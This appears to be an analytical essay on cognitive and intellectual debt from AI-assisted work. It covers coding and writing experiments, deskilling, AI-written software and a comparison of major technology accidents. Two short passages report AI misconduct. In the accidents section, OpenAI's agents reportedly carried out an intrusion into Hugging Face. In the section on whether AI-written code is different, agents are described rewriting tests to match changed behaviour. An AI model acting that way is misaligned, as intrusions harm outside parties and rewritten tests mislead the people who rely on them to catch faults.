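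Some of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own programs, and for 34% of those they found in AI-assisted ones. Because memory fades, the two programs might be equally unfamiliar to them after a few months.

Oertel and colleagues also summarize three other recent experiments. In one, Qiao and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot helped 15 people change an existing program but didn't improve their understanding of it. In another, Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in understanding among 21 people who worked with or without AI. These studies are too small to settle much. A trial that split 21 people into two groups would detect a gap as large as Shen and Tamkin's only about a third of the time.

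The third experiment, by Balepur and colleagues, may better reflect how people program now. In it, 54 students built a website with either a chatbot or a coding agent, which writes and edits the files itself. Those who used the agent later knew substantially less about their own code. If this holds generally, experiments with chatbots understate the effect of newer tools.

### Essays and brain recordings

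The best-known study of cognitive debt gives little evidence about finding errors. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three equal groups. One group wrote essays with an AI model, one with a search engine, and one with no help. The model was GPT-4o, according to The Decoder, and most participants were students from universities around Boston. Each person wrote three essays over four months, with 20 minutes for each, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity.

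The AI group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely electrical signals from different parts of the scalp are related. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. People who had not composed the sentences had less reason to remember them, so this result is less alarming than it sounds.

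Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used AI wrote without it and those who had written unaided used AI. Connectivity stayed relatively weak in those who stopped using AI. Each group had about nine people, so this could easily be a coincidence.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, but even the more usual 80% would require about 100. They also note that the team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without clearly explaining how it corrected for false positives, and that the study's results and discussion sections contradict each other about which group quoted more accurately after the swap. Weaker connectivity might reflect lower motivation or a change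 of strategy. They see no strong evidence in the study that using AI harms performance itself.

In *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna told Scientific American that her study could not show whether regular chatbot use changes how people think in the long term.

### Doctors who had the skill already

Most of these experiments concern people who were learning or who used AI for less than an hour. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 expert doctors at work in four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and afterwards used it for some patients but not others.

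The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the drop, doctors who got used to its markings had become worse at finding growths without them.

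A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the records don't show. The interval assumes that patients' results are independent, but the same few doctors examined all of them, so worse performance by two or three doctors that winter could move the average.

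A randomised trial would randomly assign some centres to get the software at once and others to get it a year later. Busier schedules and changes in the patients would then affect both groups about equally. If detection without AI fell only at the centres that had the software, it would be hard to attribute the drop to anything else. Until somebody runs such a trial, the Polish result is a good reason to look for deskilling among experts but does not establish it.

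### Long division and manual flying

Even if further trials confirm all these effects, losing a skill would harm a society only if it needed the skill again and had to rely on people who no longer had it.

Many adults have forgotten how to do long division, and it hardly matters. Calculators are cheap and almost never wrong, and someone whose calculator breaks can borrow another. A rough estimate will catch most typing mistakes. The calculation is rarely urgent, and anyone who needs the method can relearn it from a textbook in an afternoon.

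Children who never learn such skills may be worse off than adults who forget them because, as Liu and colleagues point out, more advanced skills build on them. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) describes an economic model in which basic and advanced skills keep their value while AI replaces intermediate ones. That would be a problem for beginners, who usually become advanced by spending years at the intermediate level.

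When an autopilot disconnects unexpectedly, the pilots may have seconds to respond, and they cannot send for somebody who has practised more. They spend most of their working hours watching the autopilot fly. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had kept most of their ability to control the aircraft by hand, but they had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If other experts are like these pilots, the ability to diagnose a fault may be among the first skills they lose.

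Airlines deal with this by regularly sending pilots back to the simulator, which works because airlines know which emergencies to rehearse. That is harder to know when an AI system does many different jobs. New technologies can also look safer than they are while the first generation of users is still at work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automated plants were relying on operators who had once done the work by hand, and that plants could not expect later operators to have the same skills.

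Practice may not be enough if the system keeps changing. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, imagines an engineer who built the part of a payment service that retries failed payments. Over six months she approves a series of changes written by AI, and then customers start being charged twice. She goes straight to the check she designed to prevent this and finds that it still works. One of the changes had given every retry a new identifier, so her check treated each one as a new payment. She remembers everything she knew about the system, but that knowledge is out of date. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens in practice.

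Laboratory experiments also cannot show how many people in a society need to keep a skill. Suppose only five of a company's 50 programmers can still diagnose faults without AI, and each can fix two a day. If the AI leaves them four faults a day, they have time to spare. If the AI stops working and 40 faults arrive at once, the last customer waits four days. The programmers are equally skilled in both cases, so the harm depends on how many people need their skill at the same moment. In Meng's model, lost skill leads to crises in much this way, but the model is not based on data about how fast people lose the skill.

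Hospitals could start collecting such data fairly cheaply. A clinic that uses AI to find adenomas could switch it off on a few randomly chosen days each month, have a second doctor check those patients, and record what the first doctor missed. If the number of misses rose year after year, the clinic would know, before a software failure, that its doctors were getting worse at finding adenomas on their own.

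## Software written by AI: field studies and surveys

Software is probably the best place to watch unexplained technology accumulate, because most teams keep a dated record of every change to a program and who approved it. If an AI agent writes part of a payroll system and nobody reads that part, no person has ever known why it works, so it counts as intellectual debt. This debt should be much easier to clear than modafinil's, because people can read the code. Once one programmer has studied it, the intellectual debt is gone, though her colleagues still have cognitive debt.

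### A theory in the programmers' heads

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that a program is more than its text. The people who wrote it also have a "theory" of it, by which he meant that they know how its parts relate to the work it does, why they built it as they did and how to change it. Naur thought documentation could never fully convey this knowledge.

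He gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it and received the annotated code, full documentation and advice from the group that wrote it. Their proposed additions still ignored features that the documentation discussed at length, and would have spoiled the design. The original group saw the problems immediately and suggested simpler solutions. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without that group's advice, the original structure was still visible but no longer useful.

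This is one anecdote, and the second group may have been less skilled. But it shows why Naur thought a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs.

Ginac points out that two remedies for a dead program, consulting the original team and rewriting the code from scratch, don't work for code written by AI. No original team ever had the theory, and having the AI rewrite the program is quick but doesn't give anyone a theory of the new version.

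### Cognitive debt and comprehension debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, applied Naur's idea to AI in a blog post in February 2026. She described a student team that was building a product for her entrepreneurship course. By the seventh or eighth week, they could not make even simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. She concluded that they had accumulated cognitive debt faster than technical debt.

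Storey doesn't say how much of the students' code AI had written, or how her other teams did. Students in a hurry could have had the same trouble without AI. The example shows that a team can lose track of its own program within two months, but not that AI makes this more likely.

*Comprehension Debt*, a March post by Osmani (2026), gives a reason why AI might increase cognitive debt about code, which he calls comprehension debt. When code was slow to write, a senior engineer could review it faster than a junior engineer could produce it, and reviewing taught the senior engineer how the system was changing. Now the junior engineer can generate code faster than anyone can check it carefully. The code also looks tidy, which reviewers used to take as a sign that its author had been careful.

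### What programmers report

Many programmers have written about similar experiences. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 such sources, published between February 2025 and September 2026. They found 135 candidates by searching Google and sites such as LinkedIn and Reddit, following references, adding posts they already knew, and asking an AI model to suggest more. They scored the relevant ones out of 10 for qualities such as evidence and objectivity, and kept those that scored at least 5. Fifty-eight of the 76 were articles by practitioners, and 11 came from companies, including vendors.

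The researchers broke each source into short statements about a symptom, cause, consequence or remedy, labelled the statements and grouped the labels into themes. They checked one another's labels but did not calculate how often people working independently would choose the same ones, because they regard this kind of labelling as interpretation.

Programmers described a debt that stays hidden while the software works and appears when somebody has to change or explain it. They blamed the speed of AI, shallow reviews and pressure to deliver. Several also mentioned losing the reasons behind the code. When a senior engineer leaves, some of her reasoning survives in notes and old messages, but an AI agent's reasoning may disappear when its session ends. One writer said a ten-minute repair can become a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. Others described engineers avoiding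 parts of a program they no longer trusted, and work piling up on the few people who still understood the whole system.

Two of the reported patterns would make the debt compound. Programmers who accept code without understanding it may become less able to judge the next change, and so accept that too, though Tavantzis and colleagues say that researchers have yet to investigate this loop. Complicated code also makes it harder to recognise which later complications are unnecessary. *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with lead engineers and chief information officers, describes a related problem: adding new software quickly to old systems creates a tangle of dependencies.

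The 76 sources can't show how common any of this is. The researchers were looking for accounts of cognitive debt, and their Google search required a phrase such as "cognitive debt" or "lack of understanding". A programmer whose team had no trouble would have had little reason to write such an account. The sources are also not fully independent. Their number peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey's post, although the researchers dropped those that only repeated her argument. Storey is also one of the researchers, and her posts are among the 76. Tavantzis and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns they found are in what practitioners write, so they don't report how many sources mentioned each theme.

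### Estimating the share nobody understands

Ginac defines "epistemological debt" as the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer currently has a theory of, in Naur's sense. A team would have to measure this debt to find out whether it is growing. Ginac suggests asking maintainers to explain part of the system, predict the effect of a change and diagnose a planted fault, all without AI.

Suppose four people maintain an online shop's software. They list 1,000 things it does, such as holding any refund above £500 for approval, and choose 40 at random. Each maintainer attempts all three tasks for each of the 40. The team understands a behaviour if at least one person passes all three. If nobody passes all three for 10 of the 40, the estimated debt is 25%. With a sample this small, the true figure could be from about 14% to 40%. If each person spends half an hour on each behaviour, the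 exercise would take 80 hours.

The team could not get this figure by averaging individual scores, because it depends on how much the maintainers' knowledge overlaps. If each of four maintainers understands 40% of the system and their knowledge is independent, nobody understands about 13% of it (0.6⁴). If all four understand the same 40%, nobody understands the other 60%.

The debt can also grow when someone leaves the team, even if the code stays the same. If one maintainer was the only person to pass the test for 12 of the 30 behaviours the team understood, the estimate would rise from 25% to 55% when she left.

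The biggest weakness of this method is that the maintainers can list only behaviours they have thought of. They could reduce the problem by sampling from records of what the software did for customers. They should also report important functions separately, since a plain percentage gives the colour of a button the same weight as a card payment. If managers used the scores to judge individuals, people would have a reason to hide what they didn't know. Tavantzis and colleagues recommend reporting such scores only for whole teams.

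### Twice the output and the same share of reversals

Researchers have better data on how much programmers produce. A July 2026 paper by He and colleagues reported that 802 developers were producing pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline rate, while merge and revert rates stayed flat. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before merging it into the program, and reverting a change means undoing it after merging.

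Suppose a team used to open 100 pull requests a month, merge 80 and later revert four. At 2.09 times that rate, it would open 209, merge 167 and revert about eight. Merges and reverts would both roughly double, so each merged change would be no more likely to be reverted than before.

This is evidence against the strongest form of the worry. If programmers were merging many changes they didn't understand, and those changes often broke things, the revert rate should have risen. The same evidence counts against compounding. The 80 changes form 3,160 possible pairs, and the 167 form 13,861, about 4.4 times as many. If a fixed share of pairs clashed and those clashes caused most reverts, the team would now be reverting about 18 changes a month instead of eight, and the revert rate would have doubled.

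But revert rates miss several kinds of harm. Programmers often fix a faulty change with another change instead of undoing it, and once later work depends on the first change, undoing it may be impractical. Some faults take years to appear. A change that works perfectly but that nobody understands would never be reverted. The flat merge rate could mean either that the changes were as good as before or that reviewers were checking them less carefully. Unless reviewers spent more time overall, each change got less than half the review time it used to.

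Osmani anticipated figures like these, arguing that the usual measures of speed and reliability can look healthy while understanding declines. That may be true, but it is hard to test if rising revert rates would confirm it and flat ones don't count against it. Some practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues made a more testable prediction, that the debt would eventually raise the share of changes that fail. The flat revert rate is some evidence against that prediction.

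Ginac expects teams that rely heavily on AI to notice failures as quickly as other teams and to have no more defects, but to take longer to find the cause of unfamiliar failures. He has not tested this, and the comparison would have to allow for differences in complexity, staff turnover and experience. He would accept that he was wrong if the heavy users of AI understood their systems just as well, or understood them less but diagnosed failures just as fast.

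Individual projects can now change far faster than these averages suggest. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, has described a port of 535,496 lines in 11 days, or almost 49,000 lines a day. If a careful reviewer could read 400 lines an hour for eight hours a day, reading them all would take about 167 working days, so about 15 people would have had to read every day of the project. A port is an unusually easy case, though. Unlike with a new program, programmers can run the old and new versions on the same input and see whether the results agree, and the old program's design may carry over, along with much of what its makers know.

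### Amazon's outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe failures in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. The *Financial Times* linked a series of failures to AI. According to a Fortune summary of the reporting, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the newspaper saw two versions of a document for an internal meeting. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. In a note reported by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop.

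Amazon disputes much of this. In its public reply, it says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. That denial doesn't necessarily contradict CNBC, since the "friction" could have taken another form.

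The story grew as other outlets repeated it. Pogled.info, a Bulgarian site, writes that the failures forced Amazon to introduce an emergency 90-day code-safety test. Neither Amazon's reply nor Roytburg's account of the documents mentions such a test.

In February the *Financial Times* blamed Amazon's AI coding tools for at least two outages at the company's cloud division, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. Amazon acknowledged one, in December 2025, which affected a single service in one region. It blamed an engineer's mistake in setting access permissions, and confirmed that it then began requiring a colleague's review before anyone could get access to live systems.

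These incidents are weak evidence about whether Amazon's engineers understand their software. Ginac notes that the company and the press argued over whether AI wrote the code, while the public record doesn't show what the engineer in the March incident knew. He could have trusted the tool because he was in a hurry. The wiki is more informative, because it explained how the system worked before it changed, and an AI tool turned that old explanation into new advice. Engineers misread old wikis long before AI, but a tool that answers confidently may give them less reason to check the date on the page.

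### The kernel that OpenAI's engineers could not understand

Pogled.info also reports that OpenAI's engineers had to admit they did not understand a kernel that AI had written for a graphics processor. A kernel is a small program that performs one heavy calculation on a chip. The site attributes the story to Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm.

In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a first-hand account for SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) describe visiting OpenAI's laboratory to test its new chip, an in-house design that is not a GPU. Some of the kernels run to about 3,000 lines. People helped write the early ones, but OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, later wrote fast, working kernels without intervention from OpenAI's kernel engineers. OpenAI checks the kernels for correctness. The account supports the claim that engineers did not write some of the code. They may not have read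 it either, but not reading code is different from reading it and failing to understand it. According to Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, repeatedly stressed the importance of talented engineers guiding the AI.

The detail in the SemiAnalysis account that matters more for intellectual debt is that the chip depends on fetching data from memory before it is needed. Shan and colleagues call this less predictable and harder to reason about than the methods other chips use, but they think it is acceptable because Codex can search for the kernels that run fastest. If they are right, engineers can now choose designs that are harder to reason about, because they no longer need to do as much of the reasoning themselves.

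An article on OpenAI's infrastructure in Every, a technology publication, offers better evidence that people at the company use software they don't fully understand. It reports that staff outside engineering now build their own internal tools with AI, and that when a tool breaks, its author often can't help because she doesn't fully understand it. Every gives no figures for how often this happens, and a broken dashboard inside one company is a modest harm.

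### Whether AI-written code is different

Programmers have ignored the layers beneath their code for decades. Someone who writes in Python rarely knows which machine instructions the computer will run, and few people think she should. By this reasoning, AI is one more layer that lets people work at a higher level.

The comparison with compilers is good up to a point, but a programmer who doesn't understand her compiler can rely on the people who wrote it. The compiler also follows fixed rules, so her code determines what the program will do. An instruction in English leaves many more choices open. Osmani observes that two engineers given the same written specification will produce programs that behave differently in many small ways, some of which will matter to users. When an AI makes those choices, there may be nobody who knows what they were. The argument would be much stronger if people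 could write instructions that settled every important choice, but Osmani says a specification that detailed is more or less the program itself.

Another reply is that tests can replace reading the code. This works very well when people can state exactly what the right answer is. OpenAI says that its model rewrites computer chip circuits and uses commercial design tools to verify that each new version behaves like the old one. An engineer who trusts that check has little need to understand the new circuit to know that it is correct. Software teams can do something similar by stating a rule that must always hold, such as that sorting a list never loses an item, and having a program try thousands of lists. As Ginac notes, passing shows only that none of those lists broke the rule.

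Tests still miss failures that nobody has thought of. Osmani gives the example of an on-screen item that turns completely transparent when a user drags it. An AI agent may also change how a program behaves and then rewrite hundreds of tests to match. The tests will all pass, but somebody still has to decide whether the old behaviour was the right one.

The hardest objection to answer is that people often did not understand the code they inherited from other people. Banks still run programs whose authors retired long ago. In *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software*, Ernst, Awon and colleagues (2026) collected 28,680 comments in which the programmers of nine scientific programs admitted that something was unfinished, doubtful or wrong. The paper also describes a home-made analysis program that swapped two columns of data. Nobody noticed for years, and in 2006 scientists had to retract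 five papers.

A programmer who writes a comment like "fix this later" has understood the code well enough to see a problem and has warned the next person about it. When no one has read a piece of AI-written code, there may be nobody who has noticed its problems and can leave such a warning, although an AI could add comments of its own or help somebody understand the code later.

Even so, critics of AI-written code should compare it with the code companies actually had, much of which was poorly understood. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people found more of the planted faults in programs they had written with AI than in programs they had never seen. A company whose programmers work closely with AI might therefore understand its software better than one that inherited all its code from people who have left. If agents write the code and nobody looks at it, the maintainers will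 never have seen any of it.

Nobody has yet measured which situation is more common. A company could find out by giving Ginac's three tasks every year to the maintainers of two similar systems, one written mostly by AI and the other inherited from former staff. If nobody understood a larger share of the AI-written system, and that share grew faster, the result would support the worry, which now lacks such evidence. If the two shares were about the same, AI could still increase the total amount of poorly understood software because companies would have much more software.

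## Accidents in interconnected systems

The people who run a system rarely need to explain it until it has a serious failure. Regulators or companies then often publish a detailed account, which helps to establish what failed, who understood it beforehand, how long the diagnosis took, and whether a missing explanation caused the harm, prolonged it or did neither.

### Royal Bank of Scotland, 2012

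Zittrain's first example of technical debt is the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), where a routine software change in June 2012 left millions of customers unable to use their money properly. He then discusses banks' dependence on software written in the old programming language COBOL. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2014), in which Britain's financial regulator fined three of the group's banks £42 million, the group's software was up to date, its mainframe technology was less than five years old, and it spent over £1 billion a year on maintaining its systems. The failure is nonetheless often blamed on ageing software.

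The program that failed was a batch scheduler, which puts each night's payments, deposits and other updates in the right order. On Sunday 17 June, staff upgraded the scheduler, which NatWest and Ulster Bank shared, from Version 1 to Version 2A. It ran badly on Monday, so on Tuesday they went back to Version 1. They had tested going back from Version 2, but not from Version 2A, whose extra patch made it incompatible with Version 1. After the switch back, many jobs were missing from the queue.

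Staff reloaded the missing jobs by hand. At Ulster Bank they fell so far behind that one day's processing began before the previous day's had finished, and the two interfered with each other. Most NatWest systems were working again by 26 June, but most of Ulster Bank's took until 10 July. RBS itself had a separate scheduler but was still disrupted because it needed information from the other two banks. At least 6.5 million customers were affected.

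In 2010, internal auditors had identified the risk of a batch failure. They couldn't fully test the safeguards because staff had kept too few records of earlier reversals, but the auditors left this out of their final report. The team therefore didn't know one important fact about two versions of a program, which a realistic test would have revealed. The damage then spread to a second bank because the two banks shared a scheduler. According to RBS (2014), the group has since set up four separate schedulers, and the processing now runs twice as fast.

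Replacing old bank software can also cause failures. In April 2018 another British bank, TSB, moved about five million customers from its former owner's system to a new one, and up to 1.9 million of them lost online access to their accounts. The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB's board, found that testers had tried heavy traffic on only one of the two data centres. As at RBS, staff had tested a different version of the system from the one they relied on.

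### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Lion Air's in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines' in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

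Boeing understood what MCAS did. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator in 2012, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2016 the American aviation regulator agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had misled the regulator about when MCAS could operate.

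Boeing's own understanding was also incomplete. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the company had tested how pilots reacted when MCAS activated by mistake, but without the other alarms that a broken sensor would set off at the same time. Each alarm had a known meaning, but nobody had checked whether a crew could deal with all of them at once while MCAS was pushing the aircraft's nose down.

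Boeing told airlines about MCAS by name and explained the danger within two weeks of the first crash, more than four months before the second. In December 2018 the regulator estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, yet the aircraft kept flying. In the second crash, the Ethiopian pilots switched off the motor that moved the tail, as Boeing had advised, but at high speed they couldn't move it back by hand. When they switched the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

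### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Some large companies' shares briefly traded for a penny. American regulators published their explanation nearly five months later.

The 2010 flash crash began with an investment firm's order to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and resell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

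CME, which runs the exchange where the contracts traded, objected that the firm had sold more than half of them while prices were already rising. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with helping cause the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and placing such orders. But the economists Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash.

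Of these accidents, this one is closest to intellectual debt. The people who wrote each program knew its rules, but nobody had a theory of the market that would have predicted the crash, and specialists still disagreed about its cause years later. Yet ending the fall did not require an explanation. When the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Regulators introduced similar pauses for individual shares in June, three months before they published their account of the crash.

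### Two booksellers

The two Amazon booksellers whose prices Michael Eisen studied produced a similar feedback loop, but slowly enough for people to follow. The Register (2011), citing his blog, reports that profnath charged 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, while bordeebook charged about 27% more than profnath.

The two rules together multiplied each price by about 1.268 each round. At one round a day, a $100 book would pass $1 million in 39 days. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that the price reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed and lowered it.

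Anyone who had seen both rules could have predicted this by multiplying the number in one by the number in the other. If the product is above 1, prices rise without limit, and if it is below 1, they fall towards zero. Two sellers who both used profnath's rule would halve their prices about every 204 rounds. But neither seller had any reason to know the other's rule. A maximum price of $500 in either program would have stopped the rise, even if its owner knew nothing about the other seller.

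### CrowdStrike, 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) attributes the crashes to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The program on each computer had been written for 20, and the update supplied 21. When the program tried to use the last one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Earlier updates of the same type had worked because none required the program to check the twenty-first input.

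The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes and published its full analysis 18 days after the outage. Recovery took much longer than finding the fault, because many of the computers could no longer start properly and people had to repair them one at a time. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

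Engineers could have prevented these crashes without a deeper theory of their software. They could have installed the update on a few test computers first, or sent it to customers in stages. If 1% of the affected computers had received it an hour before the rest, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

### The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. In October 2025 a failure in its northern Virginia data centres disrupted thousands of websites and apps around the world, including Signal and Snapchat, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*.

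AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a flaw in a system designed to be reliable. Other programs find DynamoDB, an AWS database, by looking up its network address. One program regularly writes a new list of addresses, and three independent copies of a second program, called Enactors, put the latest list into use. AWS runs three copies in case one fails.

On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. It checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it could install that list, a second Enactor installed a much newer one. The slow Enactor then replaced the newer list with its old one. The second Enactor deleted old lists during its normal cleanup, including the one now in use. This left DynamoDB without an address, and the automatic system could not repair it. Each step made sense on its own, and having backup copies of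 the Enactor made the accident possible, as Perrow's theory would suggest.

Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours. But the outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours because other systems had also failed. The programs that manage AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When the programs tried to reconnect to all of these servers, their attempts expired before finishing, and new attempts added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted some of the programs.

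Another safety device then made things worse by removing healthy equipment from service. Its automatic checks had found that the equipment was not responding, because the equipment's network settings had not arrived yet. Engineers had to switch off the automatic removal.

The Pragmatic Engineer notes that AWS's summary doesn't explain why recovery took so long, and that some journalists blamed the departure of experienced staff. That is possible, but AWS found the original fault within an hour, which suggests it still had people who knew the system well. They apparently knew less about how its parts would behave while recovering together, and most of the outage came after they fixed the original fault.

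### What the missing explanations did

| Accident | What failed | Who understood it beforehand | Time to diagnosis | Role of a missing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBS, 2012 | Reversal of an upgrade | Staff knew the scheduler, but not that two versions were incompatible | No exact time published; repairs took one to three weeks | Partly caused the harm, though a test would have prevented it |
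| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Flight software that relied on one sensor | Boeing, but not the pilots | Under two weeks for the main cause | Mostly neither; Boeing withheld what it knew |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Trading programs that reacted to each other | Each program's owner, but nobody for the whole market | Nearly five months, then years of dispute | Caused the harm |
| Booksellers, 2011 | Two pricing rules | Each seller knew its own rule | A few days | Caused the harm |
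| CrowdStrike, 2024 | An update with one item too many | The company's engineers could explain the program | 78 minutes to withdraw the update | Neither |
| AWS, 2025 | Two copies of a program that acted in the wrong order | Engineers knew the parts, but had not foreseen the combination | 50 minutes for the first fault | Partly caused the harm and probably prolonged it |

The accidents in the table fit Zittrain's thesis poorly. The only fatal ones happened mainly because a company withheld information and regulators let the aircraft keep flying. CrowdStrike's update did so much damage because it went to millions of computers at once. The two clearest cases of a missing explanation were the flash crash, which largely reversed the same afternoon, and an overpriced book that nobody bought.

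We can't tell from six famous accidents how often each cause occurs, and official verdicts may tend to blame bad management. The FCA fined the bank for poor controls, and the Bank of England's *PRA fines Royal Bank of Scotland, Natwest Bank and Ulster Bank* (2014) announced another penalty, of £14 million, for the same failure. Regulators can punish poor controls in this way, but they can't fine anyone for economists' lack of a good theory of markets. Investigators who find a missed test may have little reason to ask whether the system had become too complicated to test fully.

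The table may also understate the risk from AI, because none of these failures began inside a trained model. CrowdStrike's engineers could count the items in the update, and AWS's could reconstruct the order of events from records. When a trained model fails, engineers can replace it with an older version, but they can't find the fault by reading its weights. Even finding out which system acted can take time. According to OpenAI's incident report, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, suffered an intrusion on 11–13 July 2026, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

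### When everyone uses the same model

Several of these accidents spread because many people depended on one product. Computer scientists call the equivalent danger in automated decisions "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with a region that plants a single crop. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan used a model of companies ranking job applicants to show that companies can hire worse employees overall if they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any alternative available to them. If the algorithm overlooks a good applicant, every company overlooks her, though a less accurate recruiter who judges independently might notice her.

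In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues looked for the same effect in real systems. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), they found "outcome homogenization", in which separately deployed models make the same decision about the same person. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites their results to support the idea that shared components, such as one pre-trained model, make this worse.

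Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the danger is smaller than critics suppose. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job however many algorithms the companies use, though using different algorithms may change which ten. An applicant whom every company ranks second could still end up without a job if each company has a different favourite and only one vacancy.

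They give more weight to the objection that a single algorithm wastes information, since several independent judgements are usually better than one. They suggest combining many algorithms into one that everybody would use, but are unsure whether this is practical.

The argument about jobs does not apply to most accidents. When one applicant is rejected, another gets the job, but nobody gains when a hospital's software misses a tumour. The number of missed tumours is also not fixed.

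### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Companies could try to avoid monoculture by buying models from different suppliers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether that would help. On one public leaderboard, they compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten choices per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

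Models were more likely to make the same mistakes if they came from the same company or had the same design. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, suppliers could improve each model while making the models less useful for checking one another.

The researchers then simulated companies that rank real CVs and interview the top quarter. If 20 companies chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Hedden and Raghavan would point out that an interview isn't a job, and some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the post.

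Some of the mistakes that models share on the leaderboards may be errors in the tests. If an answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer will seem to make the same mistake. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, which the first leaderboard used, contained an error.

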